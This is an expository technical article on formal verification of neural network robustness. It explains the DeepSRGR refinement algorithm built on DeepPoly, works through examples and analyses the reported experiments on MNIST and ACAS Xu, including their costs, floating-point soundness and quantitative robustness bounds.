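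The method shrinks the network by merging neurons in the same layer. To make this safe, it first replaces each hidden neuron with up to four copies. Each copy has outgoing weights of only one sign, and raising its value always moves the output in the same direction. The method then merges copies that share the same sign and direction. If raising their values raises the output, the merged neuron takes the largest incoming weight from each earlier neuron and the sum of the outgoing weights. Merging as much as possible leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer.

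One of their examples has three neurons with the incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3). The merged neuron has the weights (4, −1). Suppose the solver returns the input (1, 0), which turns out to be a false counterexample. The three original neurons give 1, 4 and 2, while the merged neuron gives 4. For each original neuron, Elboher and colleagues multiply the change in each incoming weight by the change in the neuron's value and keep the largest product. The results are 3 × 3 = 9, 0 and 2 × 2 = 4. The first neuron has the largest result, so they separate it from the merged one and run the solver again.

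This loop always ends if the solver does, because every refinement undoes part of a merger. After enough refinements, the network is equivalent to the original and can't produce a false counterexample. In tests on the ACAS Xu networks, the final network had 269 neurons on average, compared with 310 in the original. Most queries ran considerably faster than with the underlying solver, Marabou, alone.

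Neuron merging remains in use. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) cites three applications of CEGAR to networks, all built on merging. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), the verifier CORA merges neurons with similar ranges and adds an interval to the biases to cover the error. However, *nnenum* (2021), which presents a verifier of that name, reports that applying the classic CEGAR loop directly to networks makes verification slower, because the errors of the abstraction grow from layer to layer. nnenum instead combines fast abstractions with splitting ReLU neurons into their two cases.

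### From a counterexample to a region

Yang and colleagues describe DeepSRGR as similar in spirit to CEGAR, but fundamentally different in what guides refinement. DeepSRGR uses the whole region where a counterexample could lie, because a concrete counterexample is, they write, "challenging to construct in our setting".

A linear-programming solver can easily find a point in the region whenever the region is not empty, but it is less clear how DeepPoly could use that point. In the traffic light example, the false run shows which group of states to split, and the split removes the run for good. DeepPoly has no groups to split. It describes a continuous set, so excluding one point leaves infinitely many others next to it. Its precision depends on the range of each uncertain neuron, and a single point does not provide a range.

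Single counterexamples can guide refinement with other abstractions. The method in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) approximates S-shaped activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh. In each round, it tightens the approximation only where needed to exclude the spurious counterexamples found in the previous round.

DeepSRGR builds a region for each class t that DeepPoly failed to exclude. Let c be the class of the original input. The potential spurious region for t consists of all values that satisfy both DeepPoly's constraints and the inequality y_c − y_t ≤ 0, which means that t scores at least as high as c. The region is spurious if none of these values come from a real input.

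Each class other than c needs its own region. Robustness fails if class 1 beats c, or class 2 does, and so on. A linear program can't express "or", but the condition that one particular class beats c is a single linear inequality, which the solver can add to DeepPoly's list. A classifier for ten digits therefore has at most nine regions, and fewer if DeepPoly has already excluded some classes.

Nobody knows at the start whether a region is spurious. A region that contains a real counterexample can never become empty, so DeepSRGR ends with "unknown". The algorithm lacks the third CEGAR step, which tests whether a counterexample is real, so it never reports that a network violates the property. Running the network on the points that the linear programs return would add such a test with little extra computation.

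### The algorithm

The input is a network, an input x with class c, and a radius r.

1. Run DeepPoly on the L-infinity ball. Record the uncertain neurons and the classes t for which the lower bound of y_c − y_t is not positive. If there are no such classes, return "yes".
2. Take one of the remaining classes, t. Start from the result of step 1 and add the constraint y_c − y_t ≤ 0. For every class s that the algorithm has already ruled out, also add y_c − y_s ≥ 0.
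3. Ask a linear-programming solver whether any values satisfy all the constraints. If none do, class t can't win anywhere in the ball, so go back to step 2 with the next class.
4. For every input and every uncertain neuron, solve two linear programs under the same constraints, one for the smallest possible value and one for the largest.
5. If a neuron's new lower bound is at least 0, mark it as definitely activated. If its new upper bound is at most 0, mark it as definitely deactivated.
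6. Run DeepPoly again on the smaller box of inputs, using the new bounds and the settled neurons.
7. If the lower bound of y_c − y_t is now positive, class t is excluded, so go back to step 2 with the next class. Otherwise repeat from step 3, up to a maximum of N rounds.
8. If a class survives N rounds, return "unknown". If the algorithm has excluded every class, return "yes".

Yang and colleagues set N = 5 in their experiments. Step 4 takes most of the running time. With 784 input pixels and 200 uncertain neurons, for example, the first round requires 2 × (784 + 200) = 1,968 linear programs for each class.

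Steps 4 and 6 make up for each other's weaknesses. A linear program considers all the constraints at once, including the one that t wins, but it can't improve them. DeepPoly can't directly use the constraint that t wins, but it can draw tighter lines around each uncertain neuron once that neuron's range is narrower. The new lines become constraints in the next round of linear programs.

The algorithm solves linear programs only for inputs and uncertain neurons, since no other neurons cost DeepPoly any precision.

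### The example from the paper

Yang and colleagues illustrate the method on a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The network computes x₃ = x₁ − x₂ and x₄ = x₁ + x₂ + 2.5, and its two outputs are y₁ = ReLU(x₃) and y₂ = ReLU(x₄). The task is to prove that y₂ is always larger than y₁.

This is true. The value of x₄ is always at least 0.5, so y₂ = x₄, and the margin y₂ − y₁ is the smaller of x₁ + x₂ + 2.5 and 2x₂ + 2.5. The minimum margin is 0.5, and it occurs at every point on the edge of the square where x₂ = −1.

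DeepPoly gives x₃ the range [−2, 2], so the first output is uncertain. The upper line is y₁ ≤ 0.5x₃ + 1, which gives

y₂ − y₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂ + 2.5 − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 1 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5.

At x₁ = x₂ = −1 this is −0.5, so the proof fails. The network's true outputs there are y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 0.5. DeepPoly's upper line allows y₁ to be as large as 1, which produces a false counterexample.

DeepSRGR now adds the constraint y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0. Together with the line above, it implies 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5 ≤ 0, or x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ −3. Within the square, only the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (0, −1) and (−1, −2/3) satisfies this condition. It covers about 4% of the square. The linear programs find the smallest and largest values of x₁, x₂ and x₃ on the triangle, and DeepPoly uses these bounds to draw new lines.

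| Quantity | First run | After the linear programs |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | [−1, 1] | [−1, 0] |
| x₂ | [−1, 1] | [−1, −2/3] |
| x₃ | [−2, 2] | [−1/3, 1] |
| Upper line for y₁ | 0.5x₃ + 1 | 0.75x₃ + 0.25 |
| Lower line for y₁ | 0 | x₃ |
| Lower bound of y₂ − y₁ | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The second run gives the bound

y₂ − y₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂ + 2.5 − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.25 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 2.25.

The minimum over the new box is 0.25, again at (−1, −1). This contradicts the assumption that y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0, so the property holds. The proof succeeds even though the neuron's sign is still uncertain in the second run. At the corner x₃ = 0, the upper line now limits y₁ to 0.25 instead of 1.

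The bound of 0.25 applies only to the small box. For the rest of the square, the first run is enough, because 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5 is positive wherever x₁ + 3x₂ is greater than −3. The proof thus covers the square in two overlapping parts, and the failed first run determines the line between them. This proves that the margin is positive everywhere in the square.

DeepSRGR loses some precision when it replaces the triangle with a box. On the triangle, x₄ is at most 1.5, but on the box it can reach 1.833, which is the upper bound that the second run uses. The lost precision makes no difference here, but it could in a network with more layers.

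A harder version of the example needs several rounds. If the constant in x₄ is 2.1 instead of 2.5, the true minimum of the margin falls to 0.1. Working through the same steps by hand gives these values:

| Run | Range of x₁ | Range of x₂ | Lower bound of y₂ − y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | −0.9 |
| After round 1 | [−1, 0.8] | [−1, −0.4] | −0.35 |
| After round 2 | [−1, 0.4] | [−1, −0.8] | −0.075 |
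| After round 3 | [−1, −0.4] | [−1, −0.96] | 0.0625 |

Each round shrinks the region that could contain a counterexample. This tightens the upper line for y₁, and the tighter line shrinks the region further. With a limit of two rounds, DeepSRGR would return "unknown" for this network even though the network is robust.

### Why a "yes" is sound

DeepSRGR's intermediate bounds hold for any counterexamples that might exist, but not for the whole ball. In the example, the algorithm records that x₁ is at most 0, although the ball contains inputs with x₁ up to 1.

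Yang and colleagues express this as a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first round and stays true after each one. Let Spu be the condition that t beats c (plus the constraints for the excluded classes) and let Y be the current abstraction. The invariant is

f(ball) ∩ Spu ⊆ γ(Y).

Here f(ball) is the set of values the network actually produces on the ball. Every real counterexample for class t therefore lies inside the current abstraction.

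The invariant holds at the start because DeepPoly is sound on the whole ball. Suppose it holds before some round and a real counterexample exists. The counterexample's values satisfy all the constraints in the linear programs, so they lie between the minima and maxima the solver finds. Its input is therefore in the smaller box, and the signs that step 5 fixes for neurons are correct for it. When DeepPoly analyses the smaller box with these bounds, the resulting region must still contain the counterexample. If the region becomes empty, no counterexample existed, and if this happens for every class, the network is robust.

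This is also why the algorithm has to return to the first abstraction for each new class. Bounds that hold for every counterexample in class 3 may be false for one in class 5. The conclusion that the network never predicts class 3 holds on the whole ball, so it carries over to later classes, and step 2 adds it as a constraint.

The solver's bounds can be tighter than DeepPoly's lines, so using them breaks DeepPoly's rule that the region between a variable's two lines must lie inside the box given by l and u. Yang and colleagues therefore redefine the abstract element as the intersection of that region with the box. The region and the box each contain every possible counterexample, so their intersection does too.

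The method assumes exact arithmetic, but the prototype ignores floating-point errors because linear programming with guaranteed rounding was too slow for the experiments. The paper's figure for the example gives the upper bound of x₂ as −0.667, slightly below the exact value of −2/3. A program that used the rounded bound would discard a thin strip that could contain a counterexample, though in this example it contains none. A "yes" from the prototype is less certain than one from the algorithm, because a solver that wrongly reported a region as empty would produce a false proof.

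### Three optimisations

DeepPoly keeps only one lower line for each uncertain neuron to avoid an exponential number of combinations. A linear-programming solver doesn't enumerate the combinations, so it can handle both lines with one more inequality per neuron. Yang and colleagues therefore give the solver Planet's triangle, which includes both.

For the neuron t = ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1.5], DeepPoly's lower line is t ≥ x, which is too loose to prove that a class with the score t + 0.5 beats one with a constant score of 0. Refinement adds the assumption that the first class loses, which gives t ≤ −0.5. This contradicts the triangle's constraint t ≥ 0, so with the triangle the region is empty and the proof is complete. Without the triangle, the solver finds only that x is at most −0.5, so the neuron is definitely deactivated, and the proof needs a second run of DeepPoly to succeed.

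In the preprint, Yang and colleagues also shrink the region itself by replacing y_c − y_t ≤ 0 with the equation y_c = y_t. Suppose the ball contains a real counterexample. The straight line to it from the centre stays inside the ball because the ball is convex, and the scores change without jumps along the line because the network is continuous. Class c has the highest score at the start of the line but not at its end, so at some point it must tie with another class for the highest score. Proving that no such tie exists therefore proves robustness. The same argument would justify adding y_c ≥ y_s for every other class s, but Yang and colleagues add these constraints only for classes they have already excluded.

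For a robust network, the equation can't rule out any inputs in the first round. If the constraints allow a margin of 0 or less at some input, they also allow the true margin there, which is positive. Because the constraints are linear, they allow every value in between, including 0. The equation can therefore only tighten the bounds on neurons after the first hidden layer. This may help in later rounds, but in the two-input example the equation changes nothing.

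Yang and colleagues left this optimisation out of the published paper without giving a reason. The two versions report the same number of verified images and the same running times, but the preprint lists the equation among the optimisations used in those runs, while the published paper lists only the other two. It is not clear which account is right. The equation is also unsuitable for quantitative robustness, where the aim is to bound the share of misclassified inputs, because it keeps only the boundary of the region that has to be measured.

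As a last optimisation, DeepSRGR processes the classes in order of region size, smallest first, because small regions are easier to empty and each success adds a constraint that shrinks the remaining regions. The size of a region with hundreds of dimensions is hard to measure, so Yang and colleagues use DeepPoly's lower bound of y_c − y_t instead. A class with a bound of −0.5 comes before one with a bound of −20. This order wastes time if the proof fails, because the class most likely to cause the failure comes last.

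### Why the rounds need not improve steadily

Shrinking the input region can loosen DeepPoly's abstraction. Yang and colleagues show this with a single neuron, t = ReLU(x), on two input ranges.

| Range of x | Lower line | Upper line | Allows x = 1, t = 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 1] | t ≥ 0 | t ≤ x/3 + 2/3 | yes |
| [−2, 3] | t ≥ x | t ≤ 3x/5 + 6/5 | no |

The first range lies inside the second, but its abstraction contains a point that the second's abstraction excludes. DeepPoly uses the abstraction mode λ = 0 on the first range and λ = 1 on the second. When a round of DeepSRGR narrows a neuron's range, the mode can switch, and the new abstraction can include values that the previous round had excluded.

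Yang and colleagues prove that if the refinement loop ran forever, its sequence of abstractions would have only finitely many accumulation points, which are the sets it keeps coming back to. This is weaker than the convergence given by Kleene's fixed-point theorem, which doesn't apply here because it requires that a smaller input never gives a larger output. With k uncertain neurons there are at most 2^k combinations of modes, so at least one would occur infinitely often. For each combination that does, the abstractions from its rounds are nested and shrink towards a limit that is itself a DeepPoly element, and these limits are the accumulation points. If only one combination occurs infinitely often, the sequence converges to its limit.

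The loss is limited in practice. The box of inputs never grows, because each linear program includes the previous box among its constraints, and the same is true of a neuron's range while the neuron stays uncertain. Only the lines inside those ranges can become looser. The triangle relaxation removes much of this effect from the linear programs, because the triangle has both lower lines whatever the mode, and a triangle for a narrower range always lies inside the one for a wider range. Yang and colleagues found 13 regions that they couldn't empty in 50 rounds, and no neuron in these regions changed its mode after the ninth round.

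Convergence doesn't imply a proof either, because the limit can be a region that is not empty even though the network is robust. This happens in a small network with two inputs between −1 and 1. The first class has a constant score of 3. The score of the second class is the sum of four neurons:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The first two terms add up to |x₁ + x₂| and the other two to |x₁ − x₂|. The sum of these absolute values is twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, so it is at most 2, and the first class always leads by at least 1.

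All four neurons have inputs in [−2, 2], so their upper lines are half the input plus 1. The upper lines of the first two neurons add up to 2 whatever the inputs are, and so do those of the other two. DeepPoly's upper bound on the second class's score is therefore 4 at every point of the square, which makes the lower bound of the margin −1. DeepSRGR's assumption that the second class wins then excludes no input. Every linear program returns the old bounds, so the next round starts from the same bounds. The triangle, the equation y_c = y_t and a larger N don't help.

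Splitting on the signs of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ would solve this case. It divides the square into four pieces on which the network is affine, and a linear program on each piece proves a lead of at least 1. Clarke's group and Elboher's group can guarantee that their loops end with an answer because they can keep splitting until the abstraction matches the original system. DeepSRGR only narrows ranges and never splits cases, so it remains incomplete however many rounds it runs.

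## How much more did refinement prove than DeepPoly alone, and at what cost?

With refinement, DeepPoly could prove robustness on balls 10% to 38% larger. At a fixed radius, refinement proved robustness for 11 to 21 more images out of 50 on each of four networks. But on the deepest network, DeepSRGR averaged two and a half hours per image, while one DeepPoly run took at most 100 seconds.

Yang and colleagues compared refinement with DeepPoly alone on seven fully connected networks they trained on MNIST, from 6 × 20 to 6 × 500. The input region was always an L-infinity ball, as in DeepPoly's own experiments, rather than the brightening region used in the DeepSymbol tests. The Python prototype includes the group's own version of DeepPoly's rules for affine and ReLU steps. It solves its linear programs with CBC, an open-source solver, and gives up on a class after N = 5 rounds. The experiments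 ran on a server with 16-core Intel Xeon processors and 512 GB of memory, using up to 96 processes at a time.

The October 2020 preprint has the same figures as the version published at the TACAS conference in 2021, but only the published version gives a running time for DeepPoly.

### The largest verified radius

The first test used the same three MNIST images for every network. For each image, Yang and colleagues used binary search to find the largest radius that DeepPoly and DeepSRGR could each verify. The last two columns of the table are averages calculated from their results.

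| Network | Hidden neurons | DeepPoly's radii | DeepSRGR's radii | Average gain | Uncertain neurons settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 20 | 120 | 0.034, 0.017, 0.017 | 0.047, 0.023, 0.023 | 36% | 58% |
| 3 × 50 | 150 | 0.049, 0.025, 0.045 | 0.066, 0.033, 0.058 | 32% | 45% |
| 3 × 100 | 300 | 0.045, 0.024, 0.035 | 0.060, 0.030, 0.046 | 30% | 38% |
| 6 × 100 | 600 | 0.034, 0.016, 0.021 | 0.042, 0.019, 0.027 | 24% | 36% |
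| 6 × 200 | 1,200 | 0.022, 0.011, 0.021 | 0.026, 0.013, 0.025 | 18% | 23% |
| 9 × 200 | 1,800 | 0.021, 0.010, 0.017 | 0.023, 0.011, 0.019 | 10% | 20% |
| 6 × 500 | 3,000 | 0.037, 0.020, 0.033 | 0.044, 0.022, 0.040 | 17% | 43% |

The gain shrinks as the networks grow, except on the largest, 6 × 500. That network has more neurons than the 9 × 200 network but fewer layers, so depth may matter more than size. This is likely because refinement starts from a single inequality about the output scores, and the linear programs have to propagate its effect back to the inputs. Each layer of uncertain neurons adds slack, which weakens the effect. Three images are too few to test this, and the networks also differ in how easy they are to verify. For example, DeepPoly alone reached larger radii on 6 × 500 than on 6 × 100.

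The radii are given to only three decimal places, so the small gains are uncertain. On the 9 × 200 network, DeepSRGR added 0.002, 0.001 and 0.002, and 0.001 is the smallest difference the table can show.

Six of these networks, all except 6 × 500, match networks in the DeepSymbol paper by Li and colleagues in size and numbering, and may be the same ones. If so, the radii also allow a rough comparison between DeepPoly and symbolic propagation. On the 9 × 200 network, symbolic propagation verified radii of 0.004 to 0.008 around three inputs, and DeepPoly verified radii of 0.010 to 0.021 around three possibly different inputs.

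### Settled neurons

DeepSRGR settles an uncertain neuron by showing that it is definitely activated or definitely deactivated. Yang and colleagues highlight the third image on the 6 × 500 network, where refinement settled 1,269 of 1,371 uncertain neurons (92.6%) for the best of the nine wrong classes. The average over the nine was 51.1%. For the third image on the 6 × 200 network, the best class reached 23.4% and the average was 12.2%.

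A neuron that DeepSRGR settles when checking one wrong class can still change sign elsewhere in the ball. Also, as the region that could contain a counterexample shrinks, the neurons' ranges over it shrink too, and fewer straddle zero. The share of settled neurons therefore rises partly because the proof is succeeding, so a high share is weaker evidence of a better abstraction than a larger verified radius is.

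Over the 21 combinations of network and image, DeepSRGR excluded 128 classes in 368 rounds, an average of 2.875 rounds per class. About half of the classes took two rounds or fewer. In 12 of the 21 combinations, at least one class needed all five rounds.

These counts don't measure how much the repeated rounds contribute. If the solver finds at the start of the first round that no values satisfy the constraints, a single linear program completes the proof for that class before DeepSRGR refines anything. Yang and colleagues don't report how many classes were ruled out at this first check, or compare DeepSRGR with a simpler verifier that solves one linear program per class and stops.

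### Fifty images at a fixed radius

The second test used 50 random MNIST images and four of the networks, with one radius per network. Yang and colleagues describe these radii as very challenging.

| Network | Radius | Verified by DeepPoly | Verified by DeepSRGR | Average time (seconds) | Longest time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 0.037 | 14 | 35 | 781 | 3,384 |
| 6 × 100 | 0.026 | 19 | 31 | 1,689 | 7,508 |
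| 6 × 200 | 0.021 | 14 | 25 | 6,178 | 23,157 |
| 9 × 200 | 0.015 | 25 | 36 | 8,960 | 61,760 |

DeepSRGR begins with a DeepPoly run, so it verifies everything that DeepPoly verifies. DeepPoly did not verify 128 of the 200 cases, and refinement proved 55 of them. Refinement proved the largest share of these remaining cases on the 3 × 100 network (21 of 36) and the smallest on the 6 × 200 network (11 of 36).

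These counts of verified images look better than the gains in radius, especially on the 9 × 200 network, where a radius about 10% larger corresponds to 11 more images. Both results can be true if DeepPoly's limit for many images is just below 0.015. The difference in counts depends on the chosen radius. Both tools would verify every image at a very small radius and none at a large one, so the difference is greatest somewhere in between. The largest verified radius doesn't depend on such a choice, but the group measured it on only three images.

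Nobody knows how many of the 73 remaining cases DeepSRGR could have proved, because some of the networks may not be robust on those balls. An attack algorithm could have given an upper limit on the number of possible proofs by finding adversarial examples in some of these cases, but Yang and colleagues report no attacks.

### Counting linear programs

In each round, DeepSRGR solves two linear programs for every input and every uncertain neuron. For the first image on the 9 × 200 network, at a radius of 0.023, DeepPoly left 987 neurons uncertain. With 784 pixels, the first round for one class takes

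2 × (784 + 987) = 3,542 linear programs.

DeepSRGR needed 29 rounds to exclude all nine wrong classes for this image. Later rounds have fewer uncertain neurons, so the total is at most about 103,000 programs. If each took a tenth of a second, solving them one after another would take almost three hours.

The programs are also large. Written out in full, each one contains every weight of the network, about 479,000 numbers for the 9 × 200 network, plus the lines that bound the uncertain neurons. DeepSRGR also reruns DeepPoly in every round. At up to 100 seconds each, the DeepPoly runs for 29 rounds could take 48 minutes in total.

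On smaller networks, most of the linear programs are for input pixels. The first image on the 3 × 100 network had 180 uncertain neurons, and 1,568 of the 1,928 programs in its first round were for pixels. Each round therefore requires a minimum number of programs that depends on the image size, however small the network is.

The average times in the table presumably cover all 50 images, including those that DeepPoly verified without refinement. If so, the test on the 9 × 200 network took about 124 hours and produced 11 proofs that DeepPoly alone could not, or about 11 hours per extra proof. The same calculation gives about 8 hours per extra proof on the 6 × 200 network, 2 hours on the 6 × 100 network and half an hour on the 3 × 100 network. The longest single run took just over 17 hours.

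A more careful implementation could probably reduce these times. The programs within a round have the same constraints and differ only in the quantity they minimise or maximise, so a solver can start each one from the solution of the last. They are also independent, so they can run in parallel. Yang and colleagues don't mention reusing solutions or explain how the 96 processes divided the work. Neither improvement would change how the number of programs grows with the number of uncertain neurons.

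No other verifier had as much time as refinement. DeepPoly finishes in under two minutes and gains nothing from more time, but an exact solver can use hours. The group had already shown in 2019 that good bounds make Reluplex several times as fast. Planet, or Reluplex with DeepPoly's bounds, would have been a natural control for the 50 images. Without one, the test can't show whether refinement was the best use of the time.

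### More rounds

Yang and colleagues also tested whether five rounds were too few. They reran DeepSRGR on the 15 images it had failed to verify on the 3 × 100 network, raising the limit first to 20 rounds and then to 50. It verified two more images with 20 rounds and no others with 50.

The additional rounds excluded 13 more classes. Six took six rounds, one took seven, two took eight, and the other four took 13, 22, 27 and 32. Most of these exclusions did not complete a proof, because the image still had another class that DeepSRGR couldn't exclude. None of the three that took more than 20 rounds led to a new proof.

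At the end, 13 images were still unverified, and Yang and colleagues report 13 regions that DeepSRGR could not empty. The numbers match because the algorithm stops at the first class it fails to exclude, leaving exactly one such region per unverified image. It might also have failed to exclude some of the later classes, which it never checked.

In the regions that DeepSRGR emptied after five rounds, refinement settled an average of 102.8 neurons, 47.4% of them in the final round. In the regions it never emptied, refinement settled an average of only 8.54 neurons, and the last change in a neuron's sign or abstraction mode apparently came after 4.4 rounds on average.

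This pattern suggests a chain reaction. Settling a neuron removes the error its approximation introduced, which tightens the ranges of later neurons and can settle some of them too. Once enough neurons are settled, the region collapses within a round or two. If too few are settled at the start, the lines around each neuron hardly change, each round solves nearly the same linear programs as the one before, and the bounds approach a limit that still allows a counterexample.

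Some of the 13 stalled regions may contain real adversarial examples, which an attack could have found. In others, the network may be robust, but approximating each neuron separately may be too loose to prove it, as in the four-neuron network at the end of the previous section. Case splitting could remedy this, as could approximating several neurons together, which Yang and colleagues name as future work. The experiment doesn't show how many of the 13 regions fall into each group.

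With 180 uncertain neurons, running 50 rounds instead of five adds about 87,000 linear programs for a single stalled region. Stopping as soon as progress slows would avoid most of them, but it could miss a region that collapses late. The test covered only one three-layer network. In deeper networks, the effects of settling a neuron may take more rounds to spread, so a limit of five could be more restrictive.

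### Floating-point errors

A "yes" from DeepSRGR is only as reliable as the solver's arithmetic. In 2019, Li and colleagues, three of whom later worked on DeepSRGR, called soundness "an essential property of formal verification" and criticised Reluplex, Planet and the output-range tool Sherlock for relying on floating-point linear-programming solvers.

Two years later, the group's own prototype had the same weakness because, as Yang and colleagues wrote, sound linear programming "currently does not scale in our experiments". Their version of DeepPoly also omits the outward rounding that protects the original from floating-point errors. Restoring it would make the first run safe, including the 72 proofs that need no refinement, but not the later runs, because they use bounds from the solver.

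The solver may wrongly report that a region is empty. It may also stop slightly short of a true minimum and return a value that is too high, which DeepSRGR then uses as a lower bound. If the true minimum of a neuron's input is just below zero and the solver returns zero, DeepSRGR treats the neuron as definitely activated. Each result becomes a constraint in the next round, so any inputs that one round wrongly excludes stay excluded.

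Such rounding errors are normally tiny. They can make a "yes" false only if the ball contains a real adversarial example in a part that rounding removed. If the radius is well below the network's true limit, the conclusion is still true even if rounding invalidates the proof. The risk is greatest for radii close to the true limit, and a search for the largest verifiable radius moves towards them.

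A sound result does not require exact arithmetic throughout. Li and colleagues cite a 2004 paper by Arnold Neumaier and Oleg Shcherbina on safe bounds in linear programming. The standard repair takes the answer of an ordinary solver and corrects it afterwards. Suppose the task is to minimise c·x subject to Ax ≥ b, where each variable xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. Along with its answer, the solver returns a weight for each constraint. For any list y of weights that are not negative, every permitted x satisfies

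c·x ≥ y·b + Σᵢ min(rᵢlᵢ, rᵢuᵢ), where r = c − Aᵀy.

This inequality holds even if the solver's weights are inaccurate. A program only has to evaluate the right-hand side and round every step downwards.

For example, suppose we want to minimise x subject to 3x ≥ 1, with x between 0 and 1. The true minimum is 1/3. If the solver returns 0.3333334 for both x and the weight, its answer is slightly too high to be a valid lower bound. The formula gives r = 1 − 3 × 0.3333334 = −0.0000002, so the corrected bound is 0.3333334 − 0.0000002 = 0.3333332, which is valid because it is just below 1/3.

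The correction needs one pass through the constraints, which usually takes far less computation than solving the program. A similar calculation can check a claim that a region is empty. The corrected bounds can be loose if the weights are poor and the variables have wide ranges, so this might not have worked on the larger networks. Yang and colleagues don't say which sound methods they tried.

Running a standard attack on the 55 additional cases would also have been a quick, partial check for false proofs caused by rounding. In any such case, the ball would contain an adversarial example, which the attack might have found. The paper reports no such test.

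## What can be proved when a few inputs in the region are misclassified?

A single adversarial example in the ball makes local robustness false, however rare such inputs are. Yang and colleagues therefore also apply DeepSRGR to a weaker property, quantitative robustness. A network is η-robust at an input x if it assigns the same class as x to at least a share η of the ball. With η = 0.99, up to 1% of the ball may get another class. The definition allows any probability distribution on the ball, but they use the uniform one, so a set's share is its volume divided by the volume of the ball.

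At η = 1 the property differs from local robustness only in how it treats exact ties. The scores are continuous, so if another class scores strictly higher at one input, it also scores higher at every input close enough to that one, and those inputs have positive volume.

The definition comes from *Robustness of Neural Networks* (Mangal, Nori and Orso, 2019), which argues that real inputs are not adversarial and that worst-case robustness is too strong a requirement for practical networks. Yang and colleagues also cite work on detecting adversarial inputs, which treats an input as normal if the network rarely changes the label for nearby inputs. That work estimated the rate of label changes statistically, whereas Yang and colleagues wanted to prove a bound on it.

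### Adding up boxes

DeepSRGR needs only one change. If it can't rule out a wrong class t after all the rounds, it records the volume of the last box of inputs that the linear programs produced and moves on to the next class, instead of stopping with "unknown". At the end it divides the total of these volumes by the volume of the ball. If the result is 0.03, the network is 0.97-robust.

This is sound because the box for class t contains every input in the ball at which t scores higher than the original class c, so the boxes together contain every misclassified input. Where two boxes overlap, the sum counts the shared part twice, which can only make the bound larger. The sum can exceed 100%, and the bound is then uninformative.

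For each class t, the algorithm also requires c to score at least as high as every class it tried earlier. The ordinary version has already excluded those classes, but here some may remain, so the constraint can remove real counterexamples from t's region. The bound is still valid because, if s and t both score higher than c at some input and the algorithm tried s first, the box for s already contains that input.

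A box fits loosely around a region with slanted sides, but Yang and colleagues don't compute the exact volume because no practical method exists for polytopes in many dimensions. The region also involves the network's neurons as variables, so its volume in input space would be that of a projection, which is even harder to describe. Randomised algorithms can estimate such volumes, but Yang and colleagues reject them as possibly unsound because the estimate may be too small.

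The preprint's extra constraint y_c = y_t can't be used either, because it keeps only the region's boundary, where the two classes tie. If a network has one input between −1 and 1 and the wrong class wins from 0.5 upwards, a quarter of the range is misclassified, but the box around the ties is a single point with volume 0. Yang and colleagues therefore left this constraint out of the preprint's comparison of verified radii, which they wanted to hold for both properties.

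### Splitting the region

Yang and colleagues tighten the bound by splitting the input region into parts and analysing each one separately, an idea they take from the powerset domains of AI². Splitting can also save time, because the proof needs no linear programs if the parts have equal volume and DeepPoly alone fails on less than a fraction 1 − η of them. For η = 0.9 and 32 parts, DeepPoly can fail on up to three.

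The baseline in the experiment works the same way. It runs DeepPoly on each of the 32 parts and takes the share it verifies as a lower bound on η. A part that DeepPoly can't verify counts as entirely misclassified, even if only a small fraction of it could be, so the baseline's bound on the misclassified share is always a multiple of 1/32, or about 3.1%.

A small example shows how the two bounds differ. Suppose a classifier has five inputs, each between −1 and 1, and it picks the wrong class exactly when they add up to 2.5 or more. Halving each input's range divides the region into 32 parts. The figures below follow from the rules of each method.

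| Method | Bound on the misclassified share |
|---|---|
| True share | 2.5% |
| DeepSRGR on the whole region | 100% |
| DeepPoly on 32 parts | 50% |
| DeepSRGR on 32 parts | 19.7% |
| DeepPoly on 1,024 parts | 21.7% |

On the whole region, the linear programs can't narrow the range of any input. Even with x₁ = −1, the other four inputs can add up to 4, for a total of 3. When the region is split into 32 parts, DeepPoly verifies the 16 in which at least three inputs are negative, since their total is at most 2. In the ten parts with exactly two negative inputs, the linear programs halve all five ranges, which leaves a box with 1/32 of the part's volume. They can't narrow any range in the other six parts. Together, the six whole parts and ten boxes equal 6 + 10/32 parts out of 32, or 19.7% of the region.

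This network is affine, so DeepPoly's expressions are exact and all the slack comes from the boxes.

### The ACAS Xu test

Yang and colleagues tested the method on three of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with five random inputs. For each network and input, they found the largest radius that DeepPoly could verify, then increased it by 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 or 0.06. This gave 75 cases, all just beyond what DeepPoly can prove outright.

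DeepSRGR's bound on the misclassified share was at most half of DeepPoly's in more than 90% of the cases, and less than a tenth of it in more than 75%. According to the preprint, the improvement was as large as two orders of magnitude.

These ratios are weak evidence of how tight the bounds are. A bound of 5% is ten times better than one of 50% but may still be far above the true share. Running the network on a few thousand random inputs per case would have given a good estimate of that share, but Yang and colleagues report no such check. Some of the gain must come from the baseline's coarse steps, because DeepPoly on 32 parts can't give a bound between 0 and 3.1%.

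The paper gives no running times for this test. With five inputs and up to 300 uncertain neurons, one round can take 610 linear programs for one class on one part. DeepPoly could probably have analysed many more than 32 parts in the same time. In the example above, DeepPoly with 1,024 parts almost matches DeepSRGR with 32, so giving DeepPoly equal time might have removed much of DeepSRGR's advantage.

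### Boxes in many dimensions

Splitting the region is easier with five inputs than with an image. Halving every pixel's range once in a 784-pixel image would give 2^784 parts, and 32 parts are only enough to halve the ranges of five pixels.

The boxes are also harder to shrink when the input has 784 pixels. Suppose that DeepPoly's lower bound on the margin is a linear expression in the inputs whose minimum over the ball is −s. Using that expression alone, a linear program can narrow a pixel's range only if moving that pixel across its whole range changes the expression by more than s. Each of the 784 pixels accounts on average for about 0.13% of the expression's total variation. Once s exceeds the effect of the most influential pixel, the box is the whole ball and the bound is 100%.

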